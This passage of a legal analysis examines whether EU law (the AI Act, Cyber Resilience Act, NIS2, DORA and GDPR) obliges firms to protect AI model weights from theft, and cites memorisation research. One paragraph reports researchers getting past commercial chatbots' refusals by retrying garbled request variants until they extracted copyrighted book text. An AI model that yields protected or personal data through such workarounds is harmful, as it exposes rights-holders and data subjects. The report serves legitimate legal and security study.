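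The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, says in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, and that a model is an essential component but not a system on its own. On that reading, a leak of weights would matter because of its effect on the system's security. The report is weak evidence on theft, since it analysed the 2021 proposal, which did not yet mention confidentiality attacks.

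The draft European standard prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote to support Article 15(5), is more specific. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting information about training data or "model parameters", and expressly includes model extraction. A note narrows this to attacks that exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which describes copying a model through its answers much better than it describes a hacker downloading a file.

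The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity for the surrounding infrastructure from its scope but says that the requirements for it still apply. It does not settle whether Article 15 imposes any of them. One note goes beyond the Act's stated purpose by describing cybersecurity risk in terms of harm "to an organization".

On the better reading, Article 15 covers the copying of a model when the copy could help someone manipulate the system or expose people in its training data, but does not cover purely commercial loss. The duty is clearest for copying through queries, weaker for ordinary hacking, and weakest for theft by insiders. The distinction between dangerous and purely commercial theft matters less in practice than in law, because a provider cannot know a thief's motive in advance and the same encryption protects against both.

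### What following the standard would prove

A provider does not have to follow a European standard, but has a strong incentive to. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that follow a harmonised standard get the same presumption of conformity that Article 55 offers for the most capable models. An authority that doubts that such a system complies has to show where it falls short.

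The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the legal requirement. If Article 15 requires protection against ordinary hacking, a provider that fully follows prEN 18282 gets no presumption on that point, because the draft does not cover it. The draft does require providers to select measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control confidentiality attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Organisational controls appear in an annex of recommendations.

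No provider can rely on the standard yet. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025, but this draft reached the formal comment stage, called the enquiry, only on 7 May 2026. The German public could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the national standards body. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists the draft as not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. That would leave providers less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties begin, and the Commission would still have to accept the standard.

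Speeding up the standards may somewhat reduce their quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the enquiry result is favourable and leaves comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, objections to its definition of confidentiality attacks will have to wait for the second edition.

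Until there is a harmonised standard, providers must decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about which cybersecurity indicators they chose and what threshold is enough for each. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph does not mention cybersecurity. Even for robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the provisions are not specific enough and questions how much detail the standards will add.

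### What the AI Omnibus changed besides the dates

The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the text of Article 15, so "confidentiality attacks" is still undefined. The regulation did change which systems the article applies to.

The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how Article 15 and some other articles apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The protection that must be equivalent is that of health, safety or fundamental rights, so a product law could qualify without protecting models from copying. Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime altogether, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.

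The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Fewer systems will therefore have to meet Article 15. For the rest, the Commission must request standards that let companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. It must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, where it could clarify whether Article 15 covers theft.

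### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that is also such a product can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. A new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act repeats this rule to make it more visible, according to the Omnibus recitals.

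Article 12, as published by the compliance firm Prighter, sets three conditions. The product must meet the essential security requirements, and the manufacturer must have proper processes for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies with the law, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Meeting this third condition therefore still depends on whether Article 15 covers theft. The three conditions don't cover accuracy and robustness, which need separate proof.

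Recital 51 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act says that the risk assessment for such products should consider attempts to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance. It gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples, as does the matching recital in the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 77*. Neither recital mentions confidentiality attacks, but the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include protecting the confidentiality of stored data, "personal or other", for instance by encryption. If a vendor ships a credit-scoring program with the weights inside, those weights are stored data on any natural reading, so the vendor should protect them on the customer's machine. The master copy on the vendor's development servers is largely outside this duty because the law regulates the product.

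According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk duties under the AI Act. Even so, the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and does not cover a model that a bank builds for itself and never sells.

### Whether NIS2 reaches AI developers

The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for organisations in sectors that the EU considers important, such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and balance sheet total. The recruitment checklist calls NIS2 "the main cybersecurity regulation" and includes a question on whether providers comply with it. However, developing AI is not one of the listed sectors, so a company that only trains models and licenses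 them to others may fall outside the directive.

NIS2 could cover many developers because of another activity. It applies to cloud computing providers, and its recitals include software offered as an online service as a form of cloud computing. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers would find it hard to argue that this is different, although there is some room to do so because the definition refers to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. NIS2 also covers online search engines. Since NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on national law.

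NIS2 covers theft more clearly than Article 15 of the AI Act does, for the organisations it applies to. Article 21 of NIS2 requires them to take technical, operational and organisational measures to secure the systems they use for their work, and the directive's definition of security includes the confidentiality of stored data. The duty therefore extends to theft through a stolen password or by a dishonest employee, whether or not the model is high-risk. Banks are also on the NIS2 list, but DORA's more specific rules take precedence for them.

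### Four models and the duties that protect them

| Model | AI Act category | Duty under the AI Act to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55, already in force |
| Bank's credit scorer | High-risk system | Article 15(5), as far as it covers theft, from 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital's internal scheduling model | Neither category, if it only books rooms and equipment | None |
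| Lightly fine-tuned open model | Neither category, for the company that tuned it | None |

The bank's credit scorer is high-risk if it evaluates individuals. A bank that builds one for its own use is a provider, because the Act covers "putting into service" an AI system as well as selling it (text from Osborne Clarke). If the bank buys the system, the vendor has the Article 15 duty and the bank must take measures to use it according to the instructions.

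Whether the hospital's model is high-risk depends on what it schedules. A model that books operating theatres is not high-risk. If it ranks emergency patients by urgency, it becomes a high-risk triage system, and if it assigns shifts according to employees' behaviour or personal traits, it is high-risk under the employment rules. The theatre-booking model may still have some protection under NIS2, which covers most sizeable hospitals.

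Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular task. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). An open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, so the company would need 500,000 times as much computing power to reach the threshold.

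If the company cannot find out how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it is another general-purpose model. A company that crosses the threshold has a security duty only if the modified model has systemic risk. Otherwise, its duties as the new provider cover documentation and copyright. If the company turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 15 applies however little fine-tuning it did.

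### Models with no theft-related duty in the AI Act

The Act's security rules do not cover general-purpose models without systemic risk, unless someone builds them into a high-risk system. They also do not cover models made for a single task, such as translation, trading or product recommendations, when the task is not on the high-risk list. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not regulate these specialised models in their own right. The Act does not apply at all to systems built only for military or national security purposes, or only for scientific research.

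The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 does not apply to a bank's fraud detector. Yet criminals could test their transactions against a stolen copy of the detector until they found one it did not flag. The argument that stolen weights lead to later attacks is therefore as strong for a fraud detector as for a credit scorer, but the Act imposes no duty to secure the fraud detector.

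Specialised biology models are a more serious omission. A model that designs proteins or viral genomes could help someone do great harm, but the Commission's guidelines generally limit the general-purpose category to models that can generate language, images or video. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk, but only if it is general-purpose. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous biology model on an unprotected server therefore breaches neither Article 55 nor Article 15, unless it also uses the model in a high-risk system.

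## When a model is an asset that a financial firm must protect

DORA requires a bank to secure its fraud detector, but the AI Act does not. DORA has no list of high-risk uses and no computing threshold, so it can cover any model that a bank, insurer or fund manager runs. Coverage depends on whether the thing a thief would take counts as one of the firm's assets.

### DORA's two kinds of asset

Article 3 of DORA defines an ICT asset as "a software or hardware asset" in the systems "used by the financial entity". An information asset is "a collection of information, either tangible or intangible, that is worth protecting". Neither definition mentions ownership, so a bank must protect a licensed model that it runs on its own servers, even though the vendor owns it.

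A file of weights that took months to train is plainly information worth protecting. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), guidance on the ICT risks of using AI from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, classifies the model itself as software, and therefore as an ICT asset. This is less obvious, because the file contains numbers and no instructions, but it is the more natural reading, since a fraud-detection program cannot score payments without its weights.

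Whether model weights count as ICT assets or only as information assets matters because some of the detailed rules cover only ICT assets. These rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), a binding supplement to DORA. For example, firms must record the location of every ICT asset, but the regulation does not require this for information assets. Employees who leave must return all ICT assets but only "tangible" information assets. If weights were only information assets, an engineer who left with a copy in a private online account would not have to return it under this rule.

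Some models are assets even though they aren't secret. A bank that uses a model anyone can download gains nothing by hiding the weights, but it still has to keep its copy available and free of tampering.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a firm trains to adjust an existing model to its own work. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter might be two thin tables of 4,096 × 8 numbers each. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original table's roughly 16.8 million. The adapter does nothing without the original model, but if that model is free to download, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. An insurer that trains an adapter on its past claims decisions has an asset of its own, even if another company made the original model.

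A vector database stores passages of text alongside lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a language model can look up relevant passages before it answers. The database program is an ICT asset, and its contents are an information asset. The contents are often more sensitive than the model because they can include contracts and customers' letters in readable form. The consultancy Baker Tilly includes vector databases, models, training data and prompts among the things that financial firms must bring into their ICT governance.

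The definitions are hardest to apply to a model that a bank reaches only through a supplier's interface, because the weights stay on the supplier's machines. The bank arguably "uses" those machines, and Article 11 of the Delegated Regulation refers to ICT assets that a supplier operates. For these assets, the article requires the bank to set security requirements, agree on who is responsible for what, and consider ways to reduce the risks of the supplier's infrastructure. It doesn't require the bank to encrypt the supplier's files. Protecting the weights is therefore the supplier's job, while the bank protects its access keys, its documents and the answers it stores.

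| Item | Kind of asset | Whose asset | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file on the bank's servers | Information asset, and software on BaFin's reading | The bank's for DORA's purposes, even if a vendor owns the model | Protect it directly |
| Adapter trained on the bank's data | The same | The bank's | Protect it directly, or set requirements for a supplier that stores it |
| Vector database | Software, with an information asset inside | The bank's, including documents that came from customers | Protect both the program and its contents |
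| Model behind a supplier's interface | Arguably an ICT asset that the supplier operates | The supplier's | Record the dependence, set requirements, and protect its own keys and data |

### One fraud model under DORA

Suppose a bank has trained its own model to score card payments for fraud, and the weights fill a 50-megabyte file. Copying the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half a second. If the bank capped transfers at 100 kilobytes a second, stealing the file would still take only about eight minutes, whereas stealing a two-terabyte frontier model would take months. The bank therefore has to rely on knowing where the copies are, limiting who can open them, and noticing misuse.

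Article 8 of DORA requires the bank to identify the business functions that depend on ICT, the assets that support them, and the links between those assets. The bank must keep an inventory, update it after every major change, and review the classification of its assets at least once a year. For the fraud model, the inventory should cover the live copy, the copies on training servers, the backups and any old versions. Article 8 applies to "all" assets, including those on remote sites, so it covers a model that is still in development, a stage the AI Act mostly leaves out.

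Many of the stricter rules apply only to assets that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or services, or if its failure would put the firm in breach of financial law. Fraud screening at a large card issuer probably qualifies, because EU payment law requires payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud.

That definition suits outages better than thefts, because a stolen model keeps working for its owner. A model that predicts which customers are about to leave could be offline for a week without serious harm, but a competitor would find a copy very useful. Article 5 of the European Commission's rules partly corrects for this by requiring a bank that ranks its assets to consider how a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would affect its business. A stolen copy of the fraud model would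 help criminals get past it, so the bank should rank its confidentiality highly.

Article 9 of DORA requires "high standards" of confidentiality for data "at rest, in use or in transit", meaning in storage, during computation and while moving between machines. The bank must limit access to what approved work requires. It must also protect data from human error and poor administration, so a bank that leaves the weights in a folder open to all staff breaches this duty even if no attacker finds them.

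Under Article 10, the bank needs mechanisms that promptly detect unusual activity and automatically alert the staff who handle incidents. It must devote enough resources to monitor users and watch for cyber-attacks. For example, if the program that loads the fraud model into the payment system normally opens the weights file a few times a week, a data scientist's account copying the file at three in the morning should trigger an alert. The bank sets the thresholds itself, but for critical functions the Delegated Regulation requires alerting tools and a way of prioritising alerts outside working hours.

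DORA's most demanding test is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use real attackers' methods on a firm's live systems. Supervisors select which firms must do it, based on their importance to the financial sector and their risks. Articles 26 and 27 require these firms to run the test at least every three years, though supervisors can shorten or lengthen the interval. The testers need proven expertise and insurance, and the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must hire outsiders.

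Each of these tests must cover several or all of the firm's critical functions. The bank chooses which ones, and the supervisor validates its choice. If fraud screening is among them, the testers could make copying the model one of their goals, but Article 26 does not require this. A team that shows it can halt card payments may never look for the model's weights. Because the tests focus on live systems, they can also leave out the training servers, where engineers often have the freest access to the model. If the testers do copy the weights, the bank has one more copy to control. Article 27 requires contracts to ensure that storing and destroying test material creates no new risks.

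### Records, encryption keys and access rights

The Delegated Regulation turns these general duties into policies that a supervisor can ask to see. Article 4 requires the bank to record each ICT asset's identifier, location, owner and classification, the business functions it supports, its links to other assets and whether it is exposed to the internet. The Code of Practice for the most capable models expressly calls for a registry of every device that stores weights. A bank that instead entered its fraud model once, as a single asset, would struggle to show that it had recorded the location of "all" its ICT assets, since each copy is as useful to a thief as the original.

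Article 6 requires a policy on encryption, with rules for data at rest and in transit. On any ordinary reading, "data" includes a file of weights. The rules depend on how the bank has classified the data and assessed the risks, so a bank that wrongly gives the weights a low rating can follow its own policy and still leave them unencrypted. A supervisor would then have to challenge the classification first.

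Under Article 7, the bank must protect encryption keys from creation to destruction and have a way to replace any that it loses or that an attacker obtains. Replacing a key works well for protecting future messages but does much less for model weights, because a thief who has already copied both the encrypted file and the old key can still open the file. The bank therefore has to store the key separately from the file and monitor who uses the key.

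Article 21 limits each person's access to what they need to know and use. Most people who work with a fraud model need only its scores. An analyst can send it test payments and study the results without opening the weights, so the bank can restrict the weights file to the deployment software and a few engineers. The bank must avoid shared accounts as far as possible, so that it can trace each action to a person, and must withdraw access without undue delay when someone leaves. It must review access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical functions, and at least once a year for others. These rules address dishonest employees, a risk that Article 15 of the AI Act hardly covers.

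When a firm trains a model, Article 16 allows it to store real customer data in development environments only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, except for specific, approved tests of limited length. A bank can usually train a fraud model on payment data after replacing the account numbers with codes. Article 16 also requires the bank to protect the confidentiality of data in those environments, which gives the unfinished weights some protection too.

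### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects a model least while it is running. A fraud-detection model has to check each payment within a fraction of a second, so its weights stay decrypted in the server's memory all day.

The European Commission allowed for this problem. Article 6 requires encryption in use only "where necessary". If it is "not possible", the bank must process the data in "a separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures. Recital 9 accepts other measures when encryption in use is "not feasible or is too complex". The article is stricter, so a bank that merely finds such encryption inconvenient should not rely on the recital alone.

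The bank could run the fraud model on a separate server that only accepts payment data and returns scores, and that few administrators can log in to. It could also use confidential computing, which keeps the weights in a protected region of the processor. This is easier to justify for a 50-megabyte model than for one that runs across hundreds of chips.

The bank may also accept the risks that remain after its security measures. Article 3 of the Delegated Regulation allows this as long as the bank lists those risks, gives its reasons for accepting them and reviews them at least once a year. If someone later steals the weights from memory, the supervisor can ask for that list. The bank will be in a much better position if it had considered this danger and given sensible reasons for accepting it.

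### Lighter duties for smaller firms

Article 4 of DORA requires firms to apply the risk-management rules in proportion to their size, their overall risk profile, and the nature, scale and complexity of their business. The Delegated Regulation expressly applies the same principle to encryption. Recital 47, in Hannes Snellman's copy of DORA, also leaves firms free to use differently structured risk-management models that cover the same main tasks, such as protection and detection.

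Proportionality can reduce what a small firm must do, but it does not remove the duty. A regional insurer might restrict access with ordinary operating-system permissions and review them by hand, whereas an international bank would need automated tools. The insurer would still have to include its pricing model in the inventory, even if it has only one.

Article 16 of DORA goes further and replaces the main risk-management rules with a shorter set for certain firms. These include small and non-interconnected investment firms, pension institutions with fewer than 100 members, and payment and electronic-money institutions that already have exemptions under other EU laws. A microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, is exempt from some duties but must otherwise follow the main rules unless Article 16 also covers it.

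Firms under the simplified regime need only one security policy and are exempt from threat-led penetration testing and the detailed article on encryption keys. They must still classify the assets behind their critical functions, grant access on a need-to-know basis, and protect data at rest, in transit and in use.

The simplified regime fits some AI models poorly. A small firm that manages clients' savings with its own stock-picking model faces lighter rules because of its size, and it may matter little to the financial system. But the model may be nearly all the firm is worth, so its theft could put the firm out of business. A supervisor has some basis for expecting more than the simplified rules require, given the firm's "overall risk profile".

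### What BaFin adds

BaFin published its guidance on 18 December 2025, mainly for banks and insurers under DORA's full regime. It describes the document as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations and is not a binding interpretation of DORA. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), says that AI systems "must be fully embedded" in firms' existing frameworks. They must, but the obligation comes from DORA rather than the guidance, so a bank does not break a rule merely by ignoring one of BaFin's suggested measures.

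BaFin organises its advice by the stages of an AI system's life, from data collection through development, testing and operation to shutdown. This is useful for preventing theft because the model's weights move from a training server through testing into service, and then to an archive. A firm that secures only the live system leaves most of those places unprotected.

BaFin recommends role-based access rights for both models and training data, with regular checks. For a firm that runs a model on its own hardware, it suggests closely controlling access, because uncontrolled access has far greater effects with AI than without it. It warns that attackers could exfiltrate "model information" in that setting and when a firm deploys an AI assistant insecurely. It also says that insecure software, for instance from open-source libraries, could let attackers steal models. BaFin thus briefly identifies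 model theft as an ICT risk.

BaFin advises firms to delete retired models beyond recovery and to have rules for deactivating old versions. It warns that careless disposal can lead to misuse or leaks of models and historical data. One method it suggests is cryptographic wiping, in which the firm destroys the encryption key so that nobody can read the remaining files. This works only on copies that the firm encrypted.

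BaFin also recommends archiving every version of a model and its parameters, making regular backups, and periodically storing models somewhere independent of the cloud provider. These are sensible precautions against an outage and are consistent with DORA's own backup rules, but each extra copy could also be stolen. A firm that updates its fraud model weekly and keeps each version in three places has 156 copies after a year. Under Article 12 of DORA, using backup systems must not endanger confidentiality, so the archive needs the same protection as the live model. A bank could reduce the risk by deciding in advance how long to keep each version.

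BaFin says that firms must protect running systems against attacks such as adversarial inputs, model poisoning and inference attacks, which use a model's answers to infer information about the model or its training data. But most of the defences it suggests are against manipulation. For example, it recommends encrypting and signing models to prevent unauthorised changes. Encryption also stops a thief from reading a copied file, but a digital signature only shows whether someone has altered it, so signing a model without encrypting it doesn't protect against theft.

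BaFin's discussion of testing leaves out threat-led penetration testing, so a German bank gets no advice from it on whether testers should target a model's weights.

### What the European supervisors added in July 2026

On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It addresses attackers who use advanced AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than firms can repair them. It encourages firms to keep complete, continuously updated inventories of their IT assets, expressly including "AI/ML components" (ML stands for machine learning). This makes it hard for a bank to argue that its models do not belong in the inventory.

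The annex suggests that firms protect the confidentiality of their source code and critical configuration. The authorities explain that capable AI models can search leaked code for vulnerabilities, hidden entry points or "proprietary algorithms". The annex does not mention the theft of model weights, but the same reasoning applies to them. A criminal can search a stolen fraud-detection model for types of fraud it misses, much like searching stolen code for bugs, and AI tools speed up both.

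The authorities say that the annex adds no requirements and that firms should act in proportion to their size and risks, but firms can infer from the statement what supervisors are likely to ask about. The authorities are also including AI-related risks in their 2027 examinations of critical ICT suppliers. A firm that prepares only for the risks in the statement will look for intruders who might disrupt its services, and may pay less attention to an employee who quietly copies a model.

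### Whether DORA already covers model theft

There is a strong case that DORA requires financial firms to protect their AI models. Article 6 requires firms to protect all their information and ICT assets adequately against risks that include "unauthorised access or usage". The definition of a cyber-attack covers attempts to steal an asset by "any threat actor", which includes insiders. The ordinary meaning of these provisions covers a fraud model that a bank has built and stored on its own servers.

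BaFin's guidance mentions the theft of models. The binding texts do not, which is the usual objection to treating models as assets that DORA protects, but the objection is weak. DORA does not name customer databases or payment ledgers either, and nobody doubts that it protects them. Its legislators wrote general rules for every kind of asset. The omission of theft from Article 15 of the AI Act is more significant, because that Act's legislators did mention model theft elsewhere.

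The objection is stronger when it concerns how much protection a firm owes. The Code of Practice describes an attacker with ten professionals and €1 million, whereas DORA gives no comparable benchmark for a bank's models. The bank classifies its own assets, assesses the risk and chooses measures to match. A supervisor can easily fault a bank that left a valuable model out of its inventory or let every employee open the file. The supervisor will find it much harder to show that a bank with encryption, restricted access and working alerts should have done more, particularly since no authority has published a standard for securing model weights in finance.

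Ranking assets under DORA's Delegated Regulation can also understate the harm from a stolen model, because a bank considers what a loss of confidentiality would do to its own business. Suppose a bank runs a licensed copy of a powerful language model on its servers to help programmers, and the model could also help criminals break into other companies' networks. A theft might barely affect the bank, because it could keep using its copy, so it could give the weights a modest rating despite the danger to everyone else. To get stronger protection, the developer would have to require it in the licence.

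## When model weights are personal data

The GDPR could protect many models that the AI Act and DORA leave out, but it protects a model's weights only if they contain personal data. Suppose a mail-order company trains a model on its customers' complaints. The GDPR clearly covers the complaints. If a thief takes only the weights, the GDPR applies only if someone could extract information about those customers from them. Whether this is possible also determines whether the company may have to report the theft as a data breach, and whether sending the weights to a supplier abroad is a transfer of personal data.

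### The European Data Protection Board's test

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree common positions. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if it passes two tests. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both tests take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else.

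The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model that has memorised one person's phone number fails this test, even if it retains nothing about anyone else. The number counts even if it exists only as a pattern spread across the weights, because the Board includes encoded information. Inaccurate information also counts.

Authorities should consider what an attack would cost, how long it would take, and what technology is available or likely to be developed. A model can therefore stop being anonymous without changing if someone publishes a better attack. Tests against known attacks are evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

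Some models are not anonymous because they are designed to output personal data. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice and one built to answer questions about named people from its training data.

A company that claims its model is anonymous must document the claim. If the authority cannot confirm the claim from the documents, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it does not bind courts.

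### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper that took the opposite view of large language models. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, its first thesis was that merely storing such a model is not "processing" under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. On this view, the GDPR would still apply to training and to a system's inputs and outputs.

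The Hamburg DPA (2024) based its argument on how these models handle text. Software first splits a sentence into tokens, so "Katarzyna" might become "Kat", "arz" and "yna". Training then adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens tend to follow one another, and the file contains no entry for Katarzyna. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's conclusion that a trained model lacks the "direct, targeted association to individuals" required for personal data.

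Splitting a name into pieces proves little, though, because a compressed customer list also contains no readable names and is still personal data. Hamburg's stronger argument is that decompression always returns the whole list, whereas a language model never reproduces most of its training text, reproduces some of it occasionally, and also invents a good deal. Hamburg's position also avoids a practical problem. If weights are personal data, anyone who downloads an open model may owe legal duties to people they have no way of finding in the file.

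Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, is less optimistic than Hamburg's. When announcing a consultation on AI models, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER took a position between the two in *Part 19* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the answers.

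### How much models remember

Whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant is largely a question of fact, and the evidence has moved against Hamburg.

A tester who has the weights can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data. She gives it the first 50 tokens and multiplies together the probabilities it assigns to each of the next 50, which gives the chance that it will continue with exactly those tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the full passage in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token, it will do so in about one attempt in 200. Someone who has only a chat window must prompt the model repeatedly, but a passage with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

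A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would produce the next 50 tokens more than half the time. The figure for a similarly sized Llama model from 2023 was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. Popular books appear online in many copies and quotations, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation.

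Companies that sell access to a model train it to refuse such requests and may filter its answers. *Extracting books from production language models*, published by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues in January 2026, tested those defences on four commercial systems. The researchers asked each model to continue the opening of a book, then kept asking it to go on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, and the researchers recovered 77% and 70% of a Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many garbled variants of the request until one worked. They then recovered 96% of the same book from Claude and 4% from GPT-4.1, which soon refused to continue. All four models are now old, but their weights could still be stolen.

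Novels are a poor substitute for personal data in experiments, although the tester can easily check the answer, because most personal data appears online only once or twice. Older studies provide more direct evidence. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could reproduce names and contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200, and some contained personal details.

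*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), a study of email addresses by Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues, found that adding some people's details to the training data could make a model up to 7.5 times more likely to reproduce other people's details. Removing details that a model had memorised could also cause it to memorise different ones. A company that deletes the known problem cases and retrains therefore has to test the new model again rather than assume it is safe.

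A model can retain only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, partly on random data with no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model could store about 32 gigabytes. Its training data would take up around 60 terabytes as plain text, roughly 1,900 times as much, so the model must have lost nearly all the wording it saw.

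This supports Hamburg's position less than it seems to. Thirty-two gigabytes can hold a great many phone numbers, and the Board's test concerns the worst-protected person, so showing that people are protected on average does not satisfy it.

Just learning that someone was in the training data can be harmful, for instance if all the data came from patients at an HIV clinic. An attack that tries to infer this is called membership inference. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested an unusually strong version on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, it ranked a passage from the training data above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Verbatim extraction is currently the more serious threat for large models trained on web text.

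### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Two copyright judgments in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about what model weights contain. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich regional court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts produced the lyrics in recognisable form. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from all of it. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters and counted as copies even though they were stored as probabilities.

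A week earlier, the High Court in London had found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion neither store nor reproduce the photographs used in training, and so are not an "infringing copy". Getty had mainly argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, even if its weights store no pictures.

The judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the Munich court was shown lyrics that the model had reproduced and the London court saw no comparable demonstration. Neither court ruled on the GDPR, and an English judgment does not bind EU courts. The Munich court's reasoning still undercuts the claim that a model made of probabilities cannot contain specific content. Data protection law also has a lower threshold than copyright, since a model that paraphrases a patient's diagnosis discloses personal data even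 though it copies no one's wording.

### Three models under the test

A nearest-neighbour classifier is one of the simplest models. To predict whether a new patient will need intensive care, it finds the most similar past patients, say five of them, and predicts the outcome that most of them had. It learns nothing in advance, so the model is just the table of past patients. If a clinic trains one on 5,000 people, the model file contains 5,000 medical records.

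This model contains patient records that a thief can read by opening the file, although the EDPB observes that AI models usually do not contain records that anyone could isolate. Removing the names may not help, because an age, a postcode and an admission date together often identify one person. Outsiders who can only query the model may also learn who is in the table. If the model reports the distance to the nearest match, a distance of zero confirms that the table includes a patient with exactly those details. Hamburg's argument is about language models and would not help the clinic.

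A large language model trained on web text is a harder case, but on the evidence above it very probably fails the test too. It will output the birthplaces and careers of thousands of public figures, and the GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public. Some private individuals in its training data will have had their details copied across hundreds of pages, and the company would have to show that the chance of extraction is insignificant for every one of them. Filtering the model's answers would not be enough, since the Board notes that such measures may leave the risk of direct extraction unchanged.

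The third model is one that a company has trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much any single record can affect the result. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one record. For every set S of possible trained models, the guarantee requires:

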